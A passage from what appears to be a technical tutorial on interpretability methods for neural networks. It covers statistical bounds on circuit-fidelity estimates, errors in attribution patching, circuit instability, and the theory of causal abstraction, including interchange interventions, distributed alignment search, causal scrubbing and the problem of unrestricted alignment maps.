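| Keep units at random | 0.954 | 0.521 |

At $p = 0.1$, a trial swaps about 26 of the 256 units, and all three versions pass a threshold of 0.90 with 95% confidence. At $p = 0.5$, a trial swaps about 128 units, and none of the versions passes. More trials would not close the gap between 0.990 at $p = 0.1$ and 0.689 at $p = 0.5$, because the two values of $p$ test different claims.

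The effect of the outcome measure depends on the swap probability. For swap probabilities up to 0.2, Asiaee found no detectable difference between scoring by the predicted digit and by a clipped KL divergence. At 0.5, fidelity was 0.674 by predicted digit and 0.578 by KL divergence, a gap too large to attribute to chance.

### How many interventions are enough

Suppose a researcher fixes the number of trials $n$ in advance and draws each input and intervention independently from the declared distributions. Hoeffding's inequality then guarantees, with probability at least $1-\delta$, that the observed average $\hat\theta_n$ satisfies

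$$|\hat\theta_n - \theta| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The researcher therefore needs $n \ge \ln(2/\delta)/(2\varepsilon^2)$ interventions to keep the error to at most $\varepsilon$. For 95% confidence and an error of 0.02, this is $3.689/0.0008$, or about 4,600 interventions. An error of 0.01 requires four times as many. The bound holds for any distribution of scores between 0 and 1, but it requires independent draws, so 4,600 interventions on the same ten sentences would not support a claim about IOI sentences in general.

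The 5% risk of error also applies to only one claim. A researcher who scans all 144 heads of GPT-2 small and reports the best one has 144 chances of making such an error. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by 144, but estimating each head's effect to within 0.02 then requires more interventions, about 10,800 per head.

Checking the results repeatedly causes a similar problem. Hoeffding's guarantee applies to a single check at a sample size fixed beforehand. Suppose the true recovery is exactly 0.90 and a researcher hopes to show that it is higher. At any one sample size, the interval will rarely lie entirely above 0.90. But if the researcher checks after every 100 interventions and stops as soon as it does, each check adds another chance of stopping on a false result. The probability of a false conclusion grows with the number of checks and approaches certainty if they continue indefinitely.

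A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, such that every interval contains the true value with probability at least $1-\delta$ for the whole series. The researcher can then check the results at any time and stop for any reason. One construction divides the total risk among the sample sizes, allowing $\delta_n = 6\delta/(\pi^2n^2)$ at size $n$, since these amounts add up to $\delta$. This makes the intervals wider. After 5,000 trials the margin is 0.046, compared with 0.019 for a single planned check, and a margin of 0.02 takes about 31,000 trials.

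Asiaee reduces this cost with a method based on betting. For each candidate value $m$, imagine a gambler who starts with a capital of 1 and bets on whether the next score will be above or below $m$:

$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n}\big(1 + \lambda_t\,(Y_t - m)\big)$$

The stake $\lambda_t$ depends only on earlier scores. If $m$ is the true mean, the game is fair, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The confidence sequence therefore excludes every $m$ for which the capital has reached 20. When the scores vary little, the capital grows quickly for false values of $m$, so the intervals shrink faster than Hoeffding's.

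On IOI in GPT-2 small, Asiaee restored circuits of 3 to 13 heads and found mean clipped recoveries between 0.959 and 0.972. For the 13-head circuit, the betting method needed 102 trials to establish a recovery of at least 0.90 and 357 to establish at least 0.95. The Hoeffding version needed 1,875 trials for 0.90 and did not establish 0.95 within 2,000. With only three Name Mover Heads restored, 110 trials were enough to establish 0.90. This is strong evidence for an effect claim, but these heads come late in the network, so it doesn't show that they carry out the task alone. Asiaee also limits the guarantee to the estimate, so a rival explanation might score as well.

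A researcher may also want to sample more of the interventions that seem likely to expose failures. A plain average of those trials would estimate the result for a different population from the one in the claim. Asiaee corrects for this by weighting each trial by its probability under $\Pi$ divided by its probability under the actual sampling rule, so the estimate still applies to the original claim.

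### Attribution patching

These calculations assume that each trial measures the actual effect of an intervention. For large models, researchers often estimate the effect instead, because measuring it would take a separate forward pass for every component. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla for a text of 1,024 tokens.

Attribution patching replaces these runs with a gradient, which records how fast the output score $M$ changes as each activation changes slightly. If a patch would move an activation from $a$ to $a + \delta$, the estimate is

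$$\hat\Delta = \nabla_a M(a)\cdot\delta$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimate for every component at once. It is exact if the output is a linear function of the activation between the two values.

The estimate fails in the small network with $h_1 = 3x$, $h_2 = x$ and $y = \max(0,\ h_1 - h_2)$. At $x = 1$, the output is 2 and falls by 1 for each unit that $h_2$ rises. The estimated effect of setting $h_2$ to 4 is therefore −3, but the true effect is −2 because the output cannot fall below 0. At $x = -1$, the output is 0 and small changes in $h_2$ do not affect it, so the estimate is 0 for every replacement, but setting $h_2$ to −5 raises the output to 2.

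Kramár and colleagues found the second kind of failure in attention heads. When a head already puts nearly all its weight on one token, a small change has almost no effect, while a full patch may shift its attention to another token. They also found errors when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. If the direct effect is 5 and the indirect effect is −4.5, the total is 0.5, but overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10% gives a total of 0.05. Their improved method recalculates the attention weights exactly and repeats the gradient calculation, removing one layer's contribution each time.

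Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the rest of the network's response and not to the function at the patched component itself. For a smooth function,

$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) = \nabla_a M\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta + \text{remainder}$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output score. Zhang and Wang compute the middle term with one additional backward pass per component and add it to the estimate. Its size relative to the first-order estimate also serves as a warning. On Pythia-410M, a cutoff of 0.3 for this ratio caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, though only 36% of the flagged estimates were that wrong.

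A single correction can overshoot for large patches, so Zhang and Wang also divide the patch into five smaller steps. The table gives the average error, as a percentage of the range of true effects, for the five components with the largest true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
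| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The correction works very well in some settings and barely helps in others. It would not help in the small network above, where the second derivative is 0 everywhere except at the kink. Errors of this kind can change which components a researcher reports. In GPT-2 on IOI, head 4.11 ranked 7th by activation patching but 27th by attribution patching, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

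A larger sample does not necessarily remove these errors. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that a component's error tends to recur, often with the same sign, across prompts of the same task. Averaging then gives a narrow confidence interval around the wrong value. They measured some effects exactly on a few prompts and used the average error to correct the remaining estimates. This reduced the error of average effects by 75 to 79% on factual prompts, but raised it by 52% on IOI in one of their two models. A researcher still has to run the patch to confirm that a particular effect is real.

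### Sampling variance in circuit discovery

Automated circuit searches usually estimate the effect of every connection on each input, average over the dataset, and keep the connections with the highest scores. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how stable the results are. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of a connection typically had a standard deviation across inputs of about half its mean. When the effects were estimated with attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

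Méloux and colleagues then repeated the search on 100 datasets, each drawn with replacement from the original one. They measured the overlap between two circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. The index averaged 0.56 over three models and three tasks. Paraphrased prompts gave 0.80, but the two figures are not quite comparable because they did not paraphrase the prompts for one of the tasks.

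Méloux and colleagues conclude that a component's effect is a "volatile random variable" and not a fixed property. This is true of the effect on a randomly chosen input, but the average effect over a declared population is a fixed number, and it can be estimated precisely even when the effect varies across inputs. If the standard deviation is half the mean, 1,000 independent inputs give a standard error of 1.6% of the mean. Much of the instability may instead come from the last step, where a tiny change in a connection's score can move it across the cutoff. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a few borderline connections could explain some of their results.

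The search settings also affect which circuit a method finds. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two settings of the same method gave circuits of 28 and 10 connections for a task about years. The two circuits shared only 3 connections, a Jaccard index of 0.086.

Circuits with low overlap can still implement the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes a test on six models trained to either copy a word from the prompt or recall a memorised answer, depending on a cue. Circuits from different samples of the same kind of prompt had an average Jaccard index of 0.789, but a circuit found on one sample worked almost perfectly on another, with a transfer score of 0.999. The index between copying circuits and recall circuits was only 0.211.

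Rewording a prompt can change the circuit more than resampling the data does, depending on what is reworded. Wu and colleagues found two groups of sentence templates for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small whose circuits shared almost no connections. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that rewording the instructions for a rating task changed the circuit about as much as resampling the data did, but renaming the labels in the prompt reduced the overlap between circuits by a further 10 to 25 percentage points.

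Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index under resampling is above 0.8. This threshold is reasonable for the claim that these particular connections make up the circuit. It is too strict for the weaker claim that the circuit reproduces the behaviour on new samples, since the circuits with an index of 0.789 and near-perfect transfer would fail it.

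## When an algorithm counts as a causal abstraction of a network

Different algorithms can compute the same function, so a network can give the right answer on every input without working the way a researcher thinks it does. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small to evaluate the formula $(o_1 \land o_2) \lor o_3$, where each variable stands for a simple comparison of two tokens. The network might compute the "and" first, or it might compute $(o_1 \lor o_3) \land (o_2 \lor o_3)$, which always has the same truth value. An abstraction claim is about one such algorithm, and the theory of causal abstraction defines what it means for the network's internal states to correspond to that algorithm's intermediate steps.

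### Exact transformation

Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the network (the low-level model) and $\mathcal{H}$ the algorithm (the high-level model). The map $\tau$ translates a complete state of the network, meaning the values of all its activations in one run, into a state of the algorithm. The map $\omega$ translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an exact transformation of the network if

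$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)\big) = \mathrm{Run}\big(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

for every allowed intervention $i$. On the left, the researcher intervenes on the network, runs it, and translates the resulting state. On the right, they translate the intervention and run the algorithm. Both routes must lead to the same state. Supplying an input counts as an intervention on the input variables, so the equation covers ordinary runs too.

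The allowed interventions are those for which $\omega$ is defined. Setting one neuron to 17 usually corresponds to no intervention on the algorithm, so the equation does not apply to it. The more interventions a researcher excludes, the weaker the claim. If the only allowed interventions set the inputs, the network only has to give the right outputs and have states from which $\tau$ can compute the algorithm's intermediate values. The second condition is easy to meet because the state includes the input.

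Rubenstein and colleagues introduced exact transformation in 2017 for interventions that set variables to fixed values. They required only that some suitable $\omega$ exist. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues instead define the relation for a particular pair of maps, and they extend it to interventions that modify the function computing a variable. Researchers need such interventions when a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space rather than a set of neurons.

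### Separate groups for separate variables

Exact transformation puts few constraints on $\tau$. It allows $\tau$ to compute a single high-level variable from activations all over the network, and to use the same activations for several variables. Constructive abstraction, which Beckers and Halpern introduced in 2019, is stricter. It requires each high-level variable $X$ to have its own non-overlapping group of network variables $\Pi_X$, and a map $\pi_X$ that translates the group's state into a value of $X$. Some network variables may belong to no group. The groups and their maps make up the alignment map, which determines both $\tau$ and $\omega$.

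Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate the definition with a network small enough to check by hand. Its task is hierarchical equality. Given two pairs of items, it has to output 1 if both pairs are equal or both are unequal, and 0 otherwise. The algorithm sets $B_1$ to 1 if the first pair is equal, sets $B_2$ to 1 if the second pair is equal, and outputs $C = 1$ if $B_1 = B_2$. (Each step is an XNOR gate, which gives 1 when its two inputs match.) For binary inputs $x_1$ to $x_4$, the first hidden layer of the network is

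$$h_1 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \max(0, x_2 - x_1), \quad h_3 = \max(0, x_3 - x_4), \quad h_4 = \max(0, x_4 - x_3)$$

Let $a = h_1 + h_2$ and $b = h_3 + h_4$. Each sum is 0 if its pair is equal and 1 if it is not. The second hidden layer computes $\max(0, a-b)$, $\max(0, b-a)$, $a$ and $b$, and the output weights are 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99. The output is therefore

$$y = \max\big(0,\ |a-b| - 0.99(a+b)\big)$$

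This is 0.01 if exactly one pair is unequal, and 0 otherwise. In the alignment, $B_1$ corresponds to $h_1$ and $h_2$ and is 1 when they are equal, $B_2$ corresponds to $h_3$ and $h_4$ in the same way, and $C$ is 1 when $y$ is 0. The second hidden layer belongs to no group.

Researchers test such an alignment with interchange interventions, which are activation patches made in the network and the algorithm alike: in a run on a base input, a variable receives the value it takes on a source input. Take (1, 1, 1, 0) as the base and any source whose first pair is (0, 1):

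| Intervention on the base run | First hidden layer | $y$ | Network's answer | Algorithm's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| $h_1$ and $h_2$ from the source | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Only $h_1$ from the source | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0.01 | 0 | 1 |

In the algorithm, the swap changes $B_1$ from 1 to 0, which matches $B_2$, so the output becomes 1. The network also outputs 1 if both units take their values from the source. With both units swapped, the network's output matches the algorithm's for every base and source. This is because the swap puts the hidden layer in the state it has on an ordinary input made of the source's first pair and the base's second pair, and the network gives the correct output on all ordinary inputs.

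Assigning $B_1$ to $h_1$ alone fails, because $h_1$ is 0 on both inputs and the swap does nothing. Under this alignment, the network agrees with the algorithm on 11 of the 16 combinations of a base's first pair with a source's first pair, whatever the second pair is. Only the alignment has changed, so an abstraction claim has no truth value until the researcher states the alignment.

### States that realise the same value

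The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) of the first two hidden units both realise $B_1 = 0$. They must therefore have the same effect on $C$. Suppose $i$ and $i'$ put the network in two different states that realise the same high-level value, so that $\omega(i) = \omega(i')$. The equation for exact transformation then gives

$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)\big) = \mathrm{Run}\big(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\big) = \tau\big(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_{i'})\big)$$

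The algorithm makes only one prediction for $B_1 = 0$, so if the two network states led to different answers, the prediction would be wrong for one of them. Total cholesterol fails as a high-level variable for this reason, since the same total can raise or lower the risk of heart disease. The two network states may still differ in their effects on activations that the algorithm ignores.

The requirement limits which states a map can cover. If the map for $B_1$ assigned 0 to every pair of unequal numbers in $h_1$ and $h_2$, it would cover the state (0, 200). Inserting that state into the base run above gives $y = 199 - 0.99 \times 201 = 0.01$, so the network's answer is 0 while the algorithm's is 1. The map must therefore be limited to states that binary inputs produce, such as (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0).

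For probabilistic models, *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (Englberger and Dhami, 2025) requires the distribution of the next high-level variable to be the same for all the low-level values that the researcher merges. It also defines a looser kind of abstraction, in which setting a high-level variable means drawing one of its low-level states with its usual probability. The merged states may then have different effects, but the high-level model describes only their average effect.

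An alignment can also fail because one network state would need two high-level values. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues assign a value to each network state by running the algorithm on an input that produces that state. If $B_1$ is aligned with $h_1$ alone, this method gives conflicting values for $h_1 = 0$, which occurs on both the equal pair (0, 0), where $B_1$ is 1, and the unequal pair (0, 1), where $B_1$ is 0. No map from $h_1$ to $B_1$ can be right on both pairs, so we can show that the claim is false without swapping any activations.

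### Interchange intervention accuracy

The definitions do not specify which interventions to test, as Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, point out. Researchers usually choose interchange interventions because the source input and the algorithm settle what each inserted state is supposed to mean. They then report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps on which the two models give the same output:

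$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D}\mathbf{1}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(b,\ \Pi_X \leftarrow \Pi_X(s)\big) = \mathcal{H}\big(b,\ X \leftarrow X(s)\big)\Big]$$

Here $D$ is a set of pairs of a base $b$ and a source $s$, $X(s)$ is the value of $X$ on the source, and the bracket is 1 if the outputs match and 0 if not. If the base and the source are the same input in every pair, IIA is the network's ordinary accuracy at reproducing the algorithm's answers. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how Llama handles cyclic concepts, defines abstraction relative to the dataset, requiring the algorithm to match the network on every pair in $D$.

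*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) notes that even an IIA of 100% does not establish an exact transformation, because IIA compares only the outputs and intermediate variables may still be inconsistent with the algorithm. In the XNOR network, for example, this happens with a second algorithm that stores both items of the first pair in a variable $P$ and does all the comparing in the last step. If $P$ corresponds to $h_1$ and $h_2$, every swap gives the right output, so IIA is 100%. But the hidden units are (0, 0) for both the pair (0, 0) and the pair (1, 1), so they cannot store which items the pair contains, and the abstraction claim is false.

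### Distributed alignment search

Trained networks seldom keep each variable in neurons of its own. A concept may be spread over many neurons, each of which also takes part in representing other concepts. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, describe a network that computes "and" for two binary inputs:

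$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2, \qquad o = h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$$

The answer is "true" if $o$ is positive, which happens only for (1, 1). With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping the first input's value in the algorithm makes the answer "true", but swapping $h_1$ in the network gives $o = 0.60 + 0.94 - 1.8 = -0.26$, which means "false". The hidden layer is the input rotated by 20 degrees. If the researcher rotates it back, the first coordinate is $x_1$ and the second is $x_2$. Swapping the first coordinate and then restoring the rotation gives $o = 0.08$, so the network's answer is "true", the same as the algorithm's.

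Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation. The researcher chooses a layer and the number of coordinates that will stand for the high-level variable. For an orthogonal matrix $R$ and the layer's activations $n_b$ and $n_s$ on the base and the source, the swap is

$$n' = R^{-1}\big(P_0 R\, n_b + P_1 R\, n_s\big)$$

where $P_1$ keeps the chosen coordinates and sets the rest to zero, and $P_0$ does the opposite. The network then continues from $n'$. Gradient descent adjusts $R$ to minimise the cross-entropy between the network's output after the swap and the algorithm's output after the matching swap, summed over many bases and sources. Cross-entropy is low when the network gives a high probability to the algorithm's answer. The weights of the network stay fixed throughout, so training can change only the alignment.

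Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a three-layer network on hierarchical equality until it made no errors on either training or test data. Its inputs were random vectors, and the test used vectors that it had not seen in training. They then searched for several possible high-level variables. With 16 neurons per layer and the largest intervention size they tried at that width, the IIAs were:

| High-level variables | Search method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
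|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality of each pair | DAS | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Equality of the first pair only | DAS | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Identity of the first item | DAS | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Equality of each pair | Groups of neighbouring neurons | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

The answer is binary, so 0.50 is roughly chance. In layer 1, DAS found a perfect alignment with the standard algorithm that a search over groups of neurons had missed. We would expect the fall after layer 1 if the network had combined the two comparisons by then. These scores come from the best of three runs and were measured on the data used to fit the rotation, so they show that a good alignment exists for those inputs, but not that it extends to others.

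Geiger, Wu and colleagues also checked whether the learned variable represented equality or just stored the items being compared. They searched the coordinates aligned with first-pair equality for a smaller set that held the first item's identity, and found nothing better than chance (0.51). They ran the same check on BERT, a language model they had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another. An alignment with a variable for whether one word implies another (as "dog" implies "mammal") reached 100%, but they could split its coordinates almost perfectly into separate representations of the two words. The perfect score therefore did not show that BERT computes the relation at that point.

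A search this flexible might find agreement even when the network does not implement the algorithm. As a control, Geiger, Wu and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights, which perform at chance on the task. DAS could not raise IIA in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. They see these results as evidence that DAS cannot build new behaviour out of random structure, though the small networks support that claim better than the large ones. A high IIA from a wide layer therefore needs to be compared with the IIA from a random network of the same width. The restriction to rotations also matters, because almost any algorithm can be made to fit if the map is unrestricted. Even a rotation can produce a high IIA by using hidden pathways that ordinary inputs leave inactive.

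### An abstraction claim at 90% agreement

Suppose a researcher reports an IIA of 90% and concludes that the network implements the algorithm. The conclusion could mean that the algorithm is approximately right, that it is exactly right for some inputs, or that it is right without qualification. Under the third reading, the conclusion is false.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues define the approximate reading. The researcher chooses a measure of similarity between high-level states, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic such as the mean. The algorithm is an $\eta$-approximate abstraction if the resulting statistic exceeds $\eta$. In one of their examples, the algorithm adds only multiples of 10, and an ordinary adder's numbers are rounded down for comparison. If all last digits are equally likely, the average error is 4.5. The algorithm is right in 55% of cases and off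 by 10 in the rest, so its quality depends on whether we count matches, average the errors or take the worst one. Beckers and colleagues proposed a worst-case measure in 2019. On that measure, if each swap counts only as a match or a mismatch, an algorithm with 90% agreement scores the same as one that never agrees.

The distribution of inputs matters just as much. In the XNOR network, assigning $B_1$ to $h_1$ alone gives an IIA of 69% (11 of 16) when all inputs are equally likely. If the first pair is (0, 1) in only 5% of inputs and its three other values are equally common, the same faulty alignment scores 92%. An IIA should also be compared with the score of a unit that does nothing. With all inputs equally likely, that baseline is 50%, because half of the swaps of $B_1$ should leave the answer unchanged. In a dataset where only one swap in ten should change the answer, the baseline is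 90%. Researchers should therefore report separately how often the network matches the algorithm on swaps that should change the output. For $h_1$ alone, with all inputs equally likely, it does so on 4 of 8.

The errors in the XNOR network are also concentrated in swaps that involve an input whose first pair is (0, 1). The alignment of $B_1$ with $h_1$ is right on every swap among the other 12 of the 16 inputs. Li and colleagues look for such subsets by drawing a graph with one node for each input and connecting two inputs if swaps between them match the algorithm in both directions. An abstraction is exact on a set of inputs if every two members are connected. In practice, they accept sets in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected.

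Li and colleagues tried this on their GPT-2 network for $(o_1 \land o_2) \lor o_3$, starting from an alignment, with an IIA of about 0.78, between the final answer and an intermediate activation. On nearly all inputs in the best subset, $o_1 \land o_2$ was false, so the answer was simply $o_3$. The activation apparently encoded $o_3$, which matches the answer whenever $o_1 \land o_2$ is false. Swaps among the remaining inputs also agreed well with the algorithm, but this is weak evidence, because the answer to all of them is "true" and a swap is unlikely to produce a mismatch. Li and colleagues then repeated the search with $o_1 \land o_2$ as a separate variable, which led them to $o_1$ and so to the structure of the whole computation.

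A subset of inputs chosen after looking at the failures can make any claim true. A single input that the network answers correctly always forms a consistent set, because swapping an activation with itself changes nothing. The researcher therefore has to describe the subset in a way that also applies to new inputs. Li and colleagues do this by training a classifier to predict which group an input belongs to. On the logic task, the classifier succeeded using only the truth values of $o_1$, $o_2$ and $o_3$.

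Pîslar and colleagues assign different algorithms to different inputs. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers, $X + Y + Z$, and used DAS to look for partial sums at each layer. The three numbers had separate representations up to layer 4, and only the total remained at layer 11. In the layers between, no partial sum had a perfect IIA, though $X + Y$ did better than the other two pairs. Pîslar and colleagues infer that these layers represent different quantities on different inputs. The scores alone don't prove this, because an imprecise representation of $X + Y$ on every input would also cause errors on some swaps.

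An algorithm whose only internal variable was the total had an IIA of 100% at every layer, as expected, because it doesn't specify how the network reaches the total. Pîslar and colleagues therefore report a hypothesis's strength along with its IIA. They measure strength by the number of inputs assigned to an algorithm with real internal structure. Stronger hypotheses tend to have lower IIA, because an algorithm with more steps can be wrong in more ways.

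On the strict definition, a network that departs from an algorithm on even one allowed intervention does not implement it. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that such a network strictly implements a more complicated algorithm with the exceptions written in, but they suggest that the simpler one may still explain more. For example, the simpler algorithm might test whether two inputs are equal. If an unequal pair puts the network in the state it normally has for equal pairs, and the network then answers wrongly, we can say that it misrepresented the pair. Under the more complicated algorithm, the same event counts as correct operation.

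An algorithm that only approximates a network can still be worth using in an explanation, but the strict claim that the network implements it is false. If the two agree on 90% of swaps drawn from a dataset, a researcher can truthfully claim that rate of agreement, and it may be all they need to predict the network's behaviour on similar inputs. To predict what happens on a particular input, they also need to know which swaps the two disagree on.

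### What swaps cannot test

Interchange interventions insert only states that the network reaches on some input. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) accordingly treats them as a restricted set of queries about a causal model, and as special cases of ordinary interventions that set variables to values. An algorithm and a network that agree on every interchange intervention may still disagree when variables are set to other values. In the XNOR network, no interchange between binary inputs would put (0, 200) into the first two hidden units, so these tests would miss the failure there. That failure hardly matters to someone who wants to know how the network handles binary inputs, but it does matter to someone who plans to control the network by adding large vectors to its activations.

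Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues describe an activation that has the same value on every input. Swapping in its value from another input changes nothing, so it has no role in an interchange analysis, but setting it to a new value might steer the output very effectively. They conclude that researchers who test only steering interventions may learn how to control a network's reasoning without learning how the network reasons.

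Swapping the aligned variables also leaves out activations that belong to no group. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics* notes that most tests of abstraction take the researcher's choice of relevant variables as given. Researchers have to intervene on the other variables to find out whether they influence the proposed computation.

### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues published in 2022, tests a hypothesis about which parts of a network correspond to an algorithm's variables by replacing every activation along the way to the output. A part that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant gets its value from a random input. A part that stands for a variable gets its value from a random input on which that variable has the required value. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before, so Chan and colleagues measure how much of its performance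 remains.

For the XNOR network, we can treat each pair of hidden units as one part and start from the base (1, 1, 1, 0), where the answer is 0:

1. Draw another input with the same answer, such as (0, 1, 1, 1). Its first pair is unequal and its second is equal.
2. Take $h_1$ and $h_2$ from a random input whose first pair is unequal, such as one that begins with (1, 0).
3. Take $h_3$ and $h_4$ from a random input whose second pair is equal, such as one that ends with (0, 0).
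4. Run the rest of the network. The hidden layer is (1, 0, 0, 0), so $y$ is 0.01 and the answer is still 0.

An interchange intervention changes a variable and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts, whereas scrubbing swaps states that share a high-level value and checks whether the output stays the same. Scrubbing therefore directly tests the requirement that all states realising one value have the same high-level effects. It is also a stricter test of hypotheses that omit relevant parts of the network. If a researcher assigned $B_1$ to $h_1$ alone and treated $h_2$ as irrelevant, scrubbing would fill $h_2$ with random values and the network would make mistakes.

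However, scrubbing never intervenes on the algorithm and uses it only to decide which inputs may replace one another. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out that it therefore establishes no correspondence between interventions on the algorithm and interventions on the network. Scrubbing also does not penalize hypotheses for including too much detail. If the researcher claims that $h_1$ and $h_2$ store both items of the first pair, scrubbing draws replacements only from inputs with the same first pair, and performance does not suffer. In the extreme case, a single variable records the whole input. Every scrubbed run is then an ordinary run on some input with the same answer, so the hypothesis passes whenever the network is accurate.

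## Which mappings between network and algorithm are allowed

An abstraction claim is true or false only relative to an alignment map, and the definition of causal abstraction does not limit how complicated that map can be. If any map is allowed, almost every such claim is true. Philosophers faced the same problem decades ago when they asked what it takes for a physical object to carry out a computation.

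### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary open physical system realises every finite automaton, an abstract machine that moves between a limited number of states by fixed rules. For example, a machine might alternate between two states, A and B. A rock's physical state changes slightly from hour to hour, so we can call its state at noon A, its state at one o'clock B, and its state at two o'clock A again. Under this labelling, the rock has gone through the machine's states in the right order. In 1992 John Searle argued similarly that the wall behind him implemented WordStar, a word-processing program. The philosopher Oron Shagrir points out that such arguments threaten the view that the right computational organisation is enough for a mind, because if they are right, a rock has the same organisation as a human.

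Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied with a stricter account of implementation. The labelling covers only the states that the rock went through, but the machine's rules also cover states that did not occur. If the machine would go from C to D, the rock must have a state that counts as C and would reliably lead to one that counts as D. For automata whose states have several parts, Chalmers also required each part to correspond to a part of the physical system. Together these conditions strongly constrain which systems can implement a given automaton.

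Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, answered with a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a finite period every open system implements the trace of an automaton executing a program. This may matter for theories of the mind, but it doesn't make abstraction claims trivial, because those are explicitly about what happens under intervention. Shagrir points out that even on Chalmers's account, one system may implement several automata at once, and this problem does carry over to neural networks.

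### A theorem about unrestricted maps

Causal abstraction includes versions of both of Chalmers's conditions. The network and the algorithm must agree under interventions, and each high-level variable must have its own part of the network. But these parts need not be groups of neurons, because researchers may first translate a layer's activations into an equal number of new coordinates. Distributed alignment search uses a rotation for this, although the definition requires only an invertible translation.

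Sutter and colleagues prove that the conditions rule out almost nothing if the translation can be any invertible function. Take any algorithm for a task and any network that meets five assumptions. Some translation then makes the algorithm an abstraction of the network, for all interventions whose values come from runs on actual inputs. The assumptions are:

1. The possible inputs are countable, which means that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This holds for texts and digital images, but not for inputs made of arbitrary real numbers.
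2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has at least one activation vector that makes the network give it.
4. The network is large enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answer on every input.

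Sutter and colleagues prove that the second assumption holds with probability 1 for transformers with random initial weights, if we ignore rounding, even though many steps in a transformer can map different vectors to the same result. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) that training preserves this property, and they found no two inputs with the same activations in billions of tests on six language models. The third assumption can fail for a few tokens in a large vocabulary, though in practice language models seem able to produce every token.

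The theorem does not apply to a network that discards information. In the small XNOR network, for example, the hidden units do not distinguish one pair of equal inputs from another, so no translation can recover the difference.

### Why the proof works

One IOI algorithm has a single internal variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. For example, "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to" has the order ABBA, and the answer is "Juana". "Tom and Mary found a mango. Tom gave it to" has the order ABAB, and the answer is "Mary". For simplicity, we assume the chosen layer has only two neurons.

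1. Translate the activation vector for the Juana sentence into (1, 1) and the vector for the Tom sentence into (2, 2). Continue in this way, so that each coordinate alone identifies the sentence. There are enough numbers because the sentences are countable.
2. Let the first coordinate stand for the order of the names and leave the second one spare. Swapping the first coordinate from the Tom sentence into the Juana sentence gives (2, 1). The 2 identifies a sentence with the order ABAB, and the 1 identifies a sentence whose second name is Kristi. After this swap, the algorithm answers "Kristi".
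3. No sentence produces (2, 1), so we can choose which activation vector it translates back into. Choose an unused vector that makes the network answer "Kristi".

The third assumption guarantees that such a vector exists. Small changes to the vector don't change the answer, so uncountably many vectors work, and the swaps use up only countably many. Sutter and colleagues repeat the construction for every possible mixture of coordinates and for every layer that holds a variable.

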